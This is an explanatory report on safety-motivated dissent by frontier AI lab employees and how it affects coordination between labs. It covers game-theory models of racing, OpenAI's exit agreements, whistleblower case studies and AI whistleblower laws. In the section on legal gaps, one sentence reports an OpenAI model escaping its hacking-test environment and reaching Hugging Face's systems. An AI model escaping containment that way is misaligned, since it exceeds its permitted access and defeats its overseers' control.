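# Dissent by AI Lab Employees and Its Effect on Coordination Between Labs

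## What counts as dissent, and what the labs are trying to coordinate

The few companies that train the world's most capable AI models are called frontier labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The labs compete for customers, money and researchers. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers at these companies who think they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Many of the people who build the models share this worry, and some act on it without their employer's approval.

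Dissent here means any act, lawful or not, that an employee takes against the employer's wishes on grounds of safety or ethics. A quarrel over pay does not count, nor does an objection that a manager has asked for. Some cases are unclear. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement asking the US government to help develop the means of slowing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive signed it too, so for some signers it was hardly dissent.

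### The forms of dissent

Two questions sort most of these acts: who hears of it, and does the person stay in the job?

| Form | Who hears of it | Does the person stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Managers, colleagues, perhaps the board | Yes |
| Refusal of a task | The manager and the team | Usually, unless the company dismisses them |
| Report to a regulator | A public authority, often in confidence | Usually |
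| Leak to the press | Everyone, though the source stays hidden | Usually, while the source stays hidden |
| Public criticism while employed | Everyone | Yes, if the employer puts up with it |
| Joint letter | Everyone | Usually |
| Public resignation | Everyone | No |
| Unlawful acts such as theft or sabotage | Often nobody at first | Until someone finds out |

Whistleblowing overlaps several categories in the table. It means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company, so it includes reports to regulators, some internal objections and some leaks. Whether a leak is lawful depends on what the employee hands over and what they have signed. Theft and sabotage are a different kind of act from the rest, because the employee is neither persuading anyone nor withdrawing their own labour. They belong on the list because a lab has to guard against them,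 and its precautions affect every other employee too.

The audience for dissent matters a great deal to relations between labs. A manager who hears an objection can change the plan, and a regulator can open an inquiry, but a rival lab learns nothing from an objection made to either unless news of it gets out. Leaks, letters, open criticism and public resignations can directly change what rivals believe.

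A dissenting employee who stays at a lab keeps their access to information and some influence over the work, but has a salary to lose. One who leaves may be freer to talk, but their knowledge starts to go out of date immediately. Both can happen at once, as when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026 and Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on making AI systems behave as intended, posted in support while still employed.

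The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for this choice in 1970. People who see an organisation getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. An organisation learns more from voice, because a complaint comes with reasons and a departure alone is only a warning sign. But voice tends to weaken when exit is easy. In Hirschman's example of a declining state school, the parents who care most about quality move their children first, so the school loses the people who could have told it what was wrong. A lab can lose its most worried researchers in the same way if they can find another job within a week. Loyalty may keep people from leaving, but at work it can also keep them quiet, because managers often mistake criticism for disloyalty. Exit and voice can occur together. Hirschman later described how the mass departure of people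 from East Germany in 1989 led those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. A public resignation is both exit and voice, and refusing a task is a partial exit, from the work but not the company.

### What coordination covers

Coordination between labs can mean sharing safety findings, adopting common testing standards or agreeing to limit the pace of AI development, and these require very different amounts of trust.

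Sharing findings is the least demanding form of coordination. For example, a lab that discovers how its model cheats on a safety test can tell its rivals so that they look for the same behaviour. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents joint safety research as one way to avoid a race to the bottom, in which competition leads each lab to skimp on safeguards. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, had already proposed shared research in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). It was one of their four strategies for cooperation between AI companies. The others were correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, opening more of it to oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to ethical and safety standards.

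Common testing standards would require more of labs, which would have to agree on which dangers to test for and what result should delay a release. Askell and colleagues count testing, and a willingness to delay or abandon a system that fails, as part of responsible development anyway. But testing takes time, and a company that tests while its rivals do not may lose the advantage of being first. They admit that this advantage may be weak or absent in AI, in which case much of the problem goes away. Outside checks are one remedy. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for auditors to examine AI companies' safety standards.

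Agreed limits on pace require the most from labs. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems advance across companies, not just at one. Amodei argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that work on preventing the risks needs time to keep up. Such limits could rest on law, promises between companies, or both. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), covers principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

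Pace is also the hardest of these to check from outside, because a lab's latest progress is in unreleased models known mostly to its own staff. By contrast, anyone can read a published finding, and an auditor can repeat a test.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance problem

Game theorists use payoff tables to study how companies that would all prefer a slower race can still fail to slow down. The most familiar is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied that name to the labs' position in the summer of 2026. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives the payoffs below. It is mainly about states, and it defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The table applies its payoffs to two labs. In each cell, Lab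 A's payoff comes first, and a higher number is better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Lab A's beliefs about Lab B don't change this, because even with proof that Lab B would hold back, Lab A would still do better by racing.

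Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute these payoffs. They argue that a race raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well as the loser, and that winning may bring less than its advocates expect because rivals can steal or imitate a leading model. Their revised table lowers the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 and sets the payoff when both race at 1. With these numbers, a lab that is certain its rival will hold back is indifferent between racing and restraint, but a lab with any doubt still does better to race. If the payoff of racing alone fell one more point, to 2, a lab certain of its rival's restraint would do better to hold back too.

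| Assurance problem | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Lab A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each lab's best choice depends on the other's. Lab A does better by holding back if Lab B holds back (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), and by racing if Lab B races (1 rather than 0). The situation is stable if both labs hold back or if both race. This is an assurance problem, in which each party would hold back if it were confident that the others would too.

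Suppose Lab A believes that Lab B will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to Lab A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. A credible sign of Lab B's intentions that moves *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 can therefore turn a race into mutual restraint without a fine, treaty or inspector. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a sign would not change Lab A's choice, because racing is better at every value of *p*.

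The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lab that holds back alone gets −3 instead of 0, because customers and investors leave, *p* has to exceed 0.8. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation, and four of them describe cells of the table: large shared gains when both hold back, small losses for a company that holds back alone, small gains for one that races alone, and heavy shared losses when both race. The fifth is trust between developers, which corresponds to *p*.

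Information can still help in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if cheating has consequences. If an agreement carries penalties, someone has to detect breaches. If the labs interact repeatedly, each can threaten to resume racing if the other cheats, and the strength of that threat depends on how much each lab knows about what the other is doing.

The kind of game may also depend on what the labs are coordinating on. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that casts AI safety risks as game-theoretic scenarios, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the assurance problem. This is a modelling choice, not evidence about real companies, but it fits the common-sense view that a lab gains little by being the only one to skip a test, and perhaps a lot by being the only one to keep scaling up.

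In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the game depends on how dangerous the technology is. Two profit-seeking firms continuously choose how fast to develop it, from a full stop to full speed, while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither firm gains by changing its own strategy alone). When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the firms face something very like an assurance problem.

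The model gives a sense of what counts as low. For two firms level with each other and with the safety line, pacing together is at least as good as racing together only if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here λ is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, averaged in a suitable way, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed. The term α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when both advance at full speed. Suppose that rate is 20 per cent a year and safety progresses at half of full speed. Pacing then lowers each firm's profit growth by 10 percentage points a year, and is worthwhile for them only if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster of roughly 10 per cent or more. Below that level the firms face no dilemma, because both do better racing together than pacing together, regardless of the effect on everyone else. Firms in the model consider only their own profits,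 and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing gets easier if firms also count the losses to society.

In the basic model, each firm can see exactly how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then let capabilities stay hidden inside a firm until it deploys them after a fixed delay. This makes pacing harder to sustain, especially when the delay is long, because a firm that breaks away can build a longer lead before its rival notices and responds. Real labs also have capabilities that their rivals can't see until deployment, and there are more than two labs.

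It is difficult to tell from what their leaders and staff have said whether frontier labs face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance problem. The July statement describes pressure on each company not to slow down unilaterally, which fits both tables because holding back alone is the worst outcome in each. A wish for everyone to slow together also fits both, since labs do better when both hold back than when both race. The two problems differ in what a lab would do if it knew for certain that its rivals were holding back. No lab has publicly been in that position, and a chief executive's statement about what the lab would do is weak evidence. An employee who has sat in the planning meetings may have a better idea what it would do.

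An employee's refusal or resignation can make it harder for a lab to race. A disclosure can make rivals more confident of that lab's restraint, or convince them that it never meant to hold back. One question is how an act of dissent affects the lab where it happens and the rivals who hear of it. The other is how the possibility of dissent affects a lab even when nobody resigns or leaks anything. The lab might keep its promises more carefully because an employee could expose a breach, or it might tell its employees less.

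## What an employee risks by speaking out

A lab need only worry about an employee's threat to go public if the employee might carry it out, which depends largely on what they would lose. An employee who would lose a few weeks' pay can make a believable threat, but one who could lose most of their savings, their right to live in the country and their prospects in the field usually can't. A manager who knows this can ignore the objection. Rival labs may also put a complaint down to a grudge if the employee lost little by making it, but they will find it harder to dismiss if it cost the employee a fortune.

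Much of that fortune is in shares. Equity often makes up most of a tech employee's pay, as Business Insider noted in 2024, because people accept a lower starting salary in the hope of a large gain later. The shares normally vest, meaning the employee earns them in instalments by staying. Until May 2024, OpenAI employees could not be sure of keeping even their vested shares, which most people would assume were theirs for good.

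### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, giving up legal claims against the company. The release contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company even with public information, whereas a confidentiality agreement covers only secrets. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

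The pressure to sign came from the risk of losing equity the person had already earned. The termination letter, which Hasnain quotes from Vox, gave anyone with vested units (OpenAI's form of equity) 60 days to sign the release or lose them. Someone who signed and later criticised the company could also lose them. Piper put the likely value at millions of dollars. In practice, some departing employees had only seven days to decide. When people objected to the threat of cancellation, OpenAI warned that it could also exclude them from share sales. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only in sales that the company arranges.

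The ban on mentioning the agreement did further damage by making silence misleading. Suppose a rival thinks a lab is equally likely to be keeping or breaking its safety promises, that anyone who leaves a promise-breaking lab would say so with probability 0.6, and that nobody complains falsely. If five people leave and none complains, the rival can put the chance of broken promises at about 1 per cent, treating the five decisions as independent. But if a contract has cut the probability of speaking to 0.05, the chance is about 44 per cent. A rival that has never heard of the contract will estimate 1 per cent when it should estimate 44. These numbers are invented, but restraint in an assurance problem depends on this kind of estimate, and secret contracts can make it badly wrong.

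Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company or disclosing the agreement's terms, though his confidentiality obligations still applied. Refusing put at risk equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

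Piper's first report appeared on 17 May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He added that the provision should not have been in any document and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier.

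Vox then published company papers that made those accounts harder to accept. Altman had signed incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 that contained the power to take back equity, and Kwon had signed a termination letter that stated the condition plainly, though a signature doesn't prove that the signer had read every clause. Gizmodo described hundreds of leaked documents and a pattern of high-pressure tactics. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov was free to speak by then, but he worked at Anthropic, a competitor (Fortune, 2025).

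OpenAI backed down on 23 May, six days after the first report. In a memo to former employees, which NBC Los Angeles quotes from CNBC's reporting, it wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not the person had signed. It also promised to drop non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing clauses, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. This exception probably matters most for senior people, who had the bargaining power to get such a promise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported the release of most former employees. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), the company confirmed that it had already removed the wording from its standard contract.

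If OpenAI's account is right, it never carried out the threat, and Kokotajlo did not lose his equity by refusing to sign. That does little to help the people who signed because they believed the threat. OpenAI also promised nothing in the memo about access to share sales, so former employees who held shares still had reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after the memo, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the labs know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders don't, and have weak obligations to share it. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold a lab to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except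 the company. They added that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. To make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
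3. To support a culture of open criticism in which employees can raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth demand goes furthest, because it would sometimes excuse breaking a confidentiality agreement. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first use a company's anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, the signatories wanted to keep the freedom to go public.

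Seven people signed the letter by name: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who was at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the letter. OpenAI had just promised to stop enforcing its clauses against those who had left, but current employees had other risks to worry about, and none of them signed by name. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* relays the group's complaint, first reported in The New York Times, that OpenAI had used "hardball tactics" to keep workers quiet.

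### Exit terms at Google in 2026

More than two years later, Google still had a lifetime non-disparagement agreement. Breese (2026) interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. Liguori objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli state. Google has said that this work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. Liguori wrote to her colleagues, asked to discuss the contract at a team meeting, and posted news articles in internal channels. A senior manager refused the request, and the company deleted posts containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. In April 2026, when Google signed a contract with the Pentagon for military use of its AI, she decided to leave. Her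 resignation took effect on 20 October.

She then criticised Google publicly despite the agreement. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared for dismissal, but that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". An engineer can estimate what losing a job would cost, but the cost of a lawsuit from one of the world's most valuable companies has no obvious limit. Fear of a lawsuit can deter employees from speaking out even if the company never files one.

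In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving. This helps former employees, but less than removing the clause would, since they have to trust that the policy will last. It does not protect employees who want to criticise Google and keep working there.

OpenAI and Google have both loosened their restrictions on voicing opinions, but their confidentiality terms still protect company secrets. A former employee can say that a lab is reckless, but may not be free to show anyone the test results that led them to think so. Those results would usually be more useful than the opinion to a rival trying to work out whether the lab is keeping an agreement.

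### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what happened to people who did speak up in older cases. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases span 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020, so all of them predate ChatGPT. Just over half concern companies, and most of the rest concern governments. For each case, Beri and Baker spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on interviews and press reports and filled in 58 fields. Where the evidence was unclear, they give a range whose lower figure counts every unclear case as a no and whose upper figure counts every unclear case as a yes.

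| Finding by Beri and Baker | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Some financial motive | 27% |
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
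| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |

The moral motive is clear in 26 of the 30 cases and uncertain in the other four. Whistleblowers and sympathetic reporters both have reason to exaggerate it, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at what colleagues in the same position had done. At least a third of the whistleblowers also had a grudge, so a critic may be as embittered as the company claims and still be right. The figure for money is weak evidence of whether rewards would work, because only four people used a legal process that could have paid them.

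Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, and nearly all had gone outside it by the end. Most of the insiders reported while still employed there. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same shift from internal to external reporting in a 2019 study that did not rely on famous cases. This suggests that many public disclosures start as internal objections that had no effect. In at least 40 per cent of Beri and Baker's cases, the person doubted that anyone would act on a report.

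Only four people sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it: Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked to The Intercept. Beri and Baker think a list of famous cases will leave out many people whose names never became known, and that stress may have led others to choose badly. They therefore don't conclude that whistleblowers care little for anonymity.

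That selection problem affects the whole dataset, because the lists contain people whose disclosures succeeded and became well known. They omit engineers who told a manager, lost the job and gave up, as well as those whose manager thanked them and fixed the fault. The true rate of retaliation could therefore be higher or lower than 57 to 67 per cent. Retaliation makes a better news story, which raises the figure, but it can also end a case before any reporter hears of it, which lowers the figure. The sample is also small. Even if it were representative, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39 to 73 per cent.

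The data also cannot show how many people stay quiet for fear of retaliation, since everyone in the sample eventually spoke out. At least 43 per cent of them worried about it. The figures do suggest that an employee who expects trouble has some reason to.

### Unvested stock, visas and the next job

Equity can discourage employees from speaking out even without an exit clause, because anyone who resigns gives up whatever has not yet vested. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew wide attention, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Mills contrasts him with earlier researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous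 employer, so he kept some financial interest in the industry, but giving up the Anthropic shares made his sincerity harder to question.

Most people in his position would be tempted to wait the two months. When shares vest in regular instalments, another is always coming, so a worried researcher can put off leaving several times, each time for a reason that seems sensible, while the work that worries them continues. The first demand of the Right to Warn letter would not change this, because it covers only vested benefits.

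For an employee on a work visa, losing the job can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B, the common visa for skilled staff, generally has at most 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The visa holder may have to move a family to another country, while an American colleague who makes the same objection risks a period without pay. This can discourage dissent even if the employer makes no threats. Beri and Baker propose giving foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to people who help law enforcement, but they mainly have in mind informants abroad, such as someone who knows about smuggled AI chips. An S visa might help a lab employee who reports a crime, but it seems unlikely to cover one who merely thinks that a lawful product is dangerous. Their published figures don't include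 immigration status, so it is unknown how much visa concerns discourage dissent.

An employee who criticizes a lab publicly may also struggle to find another job in the industry. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as tight-knit, which raises the social risk of speaking out, and as so well paid that a ruined career means an unusually large financial loss. They cite Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few employees get such offers, but a researcher who might get one someday has a lot to lose.

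A dissenting employee can find refuge at a rival lab, as Markov did at Anthropic, but contracts sometimes restrict such moves. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses that keep some departing DeepMind employees out of the industry for up to a year. Google defended the clauses as standard. Even on full pay, a year is a long time away from a field that moves this fast. Moving to a rival also helps most when the employee's complaint is about one company. A researcher who thinks every frontier lab is moving too quickly has few places to go within the industry.

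Employees risk less by speaking out when the company badly wants to keep them and would struggle to replace them, and this bargaining power changes over time. In 2018, employee protests led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When nearly 600 employees signed a letter against a new Pentagon deal in 2026, the leadership did not give in, and current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that tech workers had lost much of their leverage.

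### A dismissal with two explanations

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would allow sexual content, according to Gizmodo's summary, *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. The company told her it was firing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her contributions and denied that her departure was related to concerns she had raised at the company.

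Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, called the affair "shady". The safety executive objected to the product and then lost her job, but the public facts fit either retaliation or a colleague's genuine complaint against someone who happened to be a critic. An advisory council on well-being and AI had also reportedly asked OpenAI to reconsider the product, so opposition by itself does not distinguish her.

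To settle the matter, an outsider would have to know whether OpenAI would have dismissed an executive who faced the same allegation but had supported adult mode. That would require the complaint, the date managers first heard of it, the record of any investigation, and the company's treatment of other people accused of something similar. The company holds most of this information and may have good reasons not to release it, including the colleague's privacy. A dismissed employee can contest the stated reason but usually can't produce the files needed to disprove it.

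Her former colleagues had to draw conclusions from the same few facts. A colleague who saw even a one-in-three chance that she was fired for her objection would have reason to hesitate before raising another. The dismissal could therefore discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is true.

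## Where a concern can go: company channels, regulators and the law

A law can help an employee in Ryan Beiermeister's position by making the employer prove in court why it dismissed them. California now has such a law for AI companies, but whether it helps a particular employee depends on their job, what they reported and whom they told.

### Inside the company

Employees usually raise concerns at work first. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) notes in *Call on AI Companies* (2025) that three-quarters of award recipients in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to report the problem internally. AIWI also reviewed what six leading AI companies had published about their own reporting systems. Only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, and no major AI company gave figures on how many reports it received or what came of them.

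AIWI rated only how open the companies were, so a published policy that managers ignore would score better than an excellent unpublished one. Publication still matters, because employees can read a public policy without asking for it. One insider told AIWI that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", which is understandable, since asking how to report misconduct suggests that you have seen some. Another expected a formal report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Such consequences, like being given duller work, are harder for a reporting policy to prevent than dismissal.

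The comparison is now out of date. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. In late 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic was about to publish one too, and The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI had updated its own policy after similar steps by Anthropic. Transformer had criticised OpenAI's earlier version for routing reports through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing a policy. Another company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

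AIWI has since invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey developed with Coventry University. The questions cover the concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels are available. AIWI plans to publish a report. Since respondents need not name their employer, AIWI tries to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders would find easy. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might deter nervous employees. Those who take part may be unusually worried about their employer, so the survey should be better at identifying obstacles than at measuring how common they are.

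A whistleblowing policy also protects employees only as far as they can enforce it. Labs publish safety frameworks that describe how they will test for and manage severe dangers. In 2025 AIWI warned that an employee who reported a breach of such a framework had no protection unless the company's policy gave them a right they could enforce in court. This has changed in California, where a large developer must now follow its published framework or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An employee who reports that the lab skipped a promised test may therefore be reporting a breach of the law.

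### Danger and illegality

The Right to Warn signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal conduct, not conduct that is dangerous but legal. An accountant who finds fraud can point to the rule the company broke, but a researcher who finds that a model gives good advice on making a virus more contagious may have no such rule to cite, because building the model can be lawful. A lab that breaks a private promise to its rivals to slow down may not be breaking any law either.

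*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses a recent incident to illustrate the gap in legal protection. An OpenAI model escaped from the environment where the company was testing its hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government agency. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only by government employees. Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud.

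To close this gap, legislators can protect reports of danger even when no one has broken a law, or they can make more of the dangerous conduct illegal, for instance by requiring labs to publish and follow a safety plan.

| Law | Who may report | Is a lawful danger enough? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and the general whistleblower law | All employees for breaches of law, safety staff for dangers | Only for safety staff, and only above a high threshold | In force |
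| New York: general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Yes | In force |
| New York: RAISE Act | No whistleblower provision | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: general whistleblower law | All employees | Yes | In force |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Safety staff for dangers, all employees for breaches of the act | Only for safety staff, and only above a high threshold | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
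| EU: Whistleblowing Directive | Workers whose contracts fall under EU law | No, the report must concern a breach of EU law | In force |
| US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI employees | Yes | Still a bill in August 2026 |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Using public information, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as having passed that threshold by late January 2026 (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, 2026). The act does not cover a lab that trains with less computing, however capable or dangerous its model is.

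Any employee of a company subject to SB 53 can report a breach of the act, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a serious incident. California's older, general whistleblower law protects employees who do so. Only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

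It is unclear how many people the definition covers. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can count as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property, so a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would cover only the team that studies catastrophic risks. The Institute thinks a court may have to decide. Neither reading covers contractors, whom labs often hire to attack models in search of weaknesses, or the outside organisations that evaluate models.

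The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A risk to hundreds of people through many separate accidents therefore doesn't count, nor does a cyberattack of any scale that a human directs the model to carry out. The act also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which could rule out many concerns about military use.

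Under SB 53, a covered employee can take a concern to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with authority to investigate. They don't have to try the company first. The law doesn't explicitly protect disclosures to the press or the public, even in an emergency.

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the company to update the person who made the report every month. Each quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its directors and officers, except anyone the report accuses. The concern therefore reaches people who can stop a release, and they can't later claim they weren't told.

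The channel's anonymity is limited. If only covered employees can use it, few people may be in a position to have written a given report, and SB 53 does not forbid the company to work out which of them did. The Institute also found that employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but are protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. An employee who is sincere but has little evidence can therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the act if the company punishes them.

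SB 53 protects employees most once a dispute reaches court. The employee has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. It can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. The penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, which is trivial for a company of this size, so any real deterrent comes from the lawsuit.

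Earlier drafts of the act would have let any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer qualify as a whistleblower. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower definition to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the act passed. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the newspaper that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his office would not name the people involved.

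The whistleblower support group The Signals Network and the privacy group Oakland Privacy, both early supporters of the bill, criticised the narrowing. The statute still protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe in a danger, even if they turn out to be wrong. It also protects reports of broken safety commitments, even if nobody was hurt. The Public Press therefore overstates the limits when it reports that employees have protection only after harm has occurred or if they predict a catastrophe.

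### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, resembles SB 53 in most respects but contains no protection for whistleblowers, though it leaves employees' existing rights intact. METR's summary table lists the two laws' obligations as the same, except that RAISE requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. Employees, like any member of the public, can report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must review companies' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

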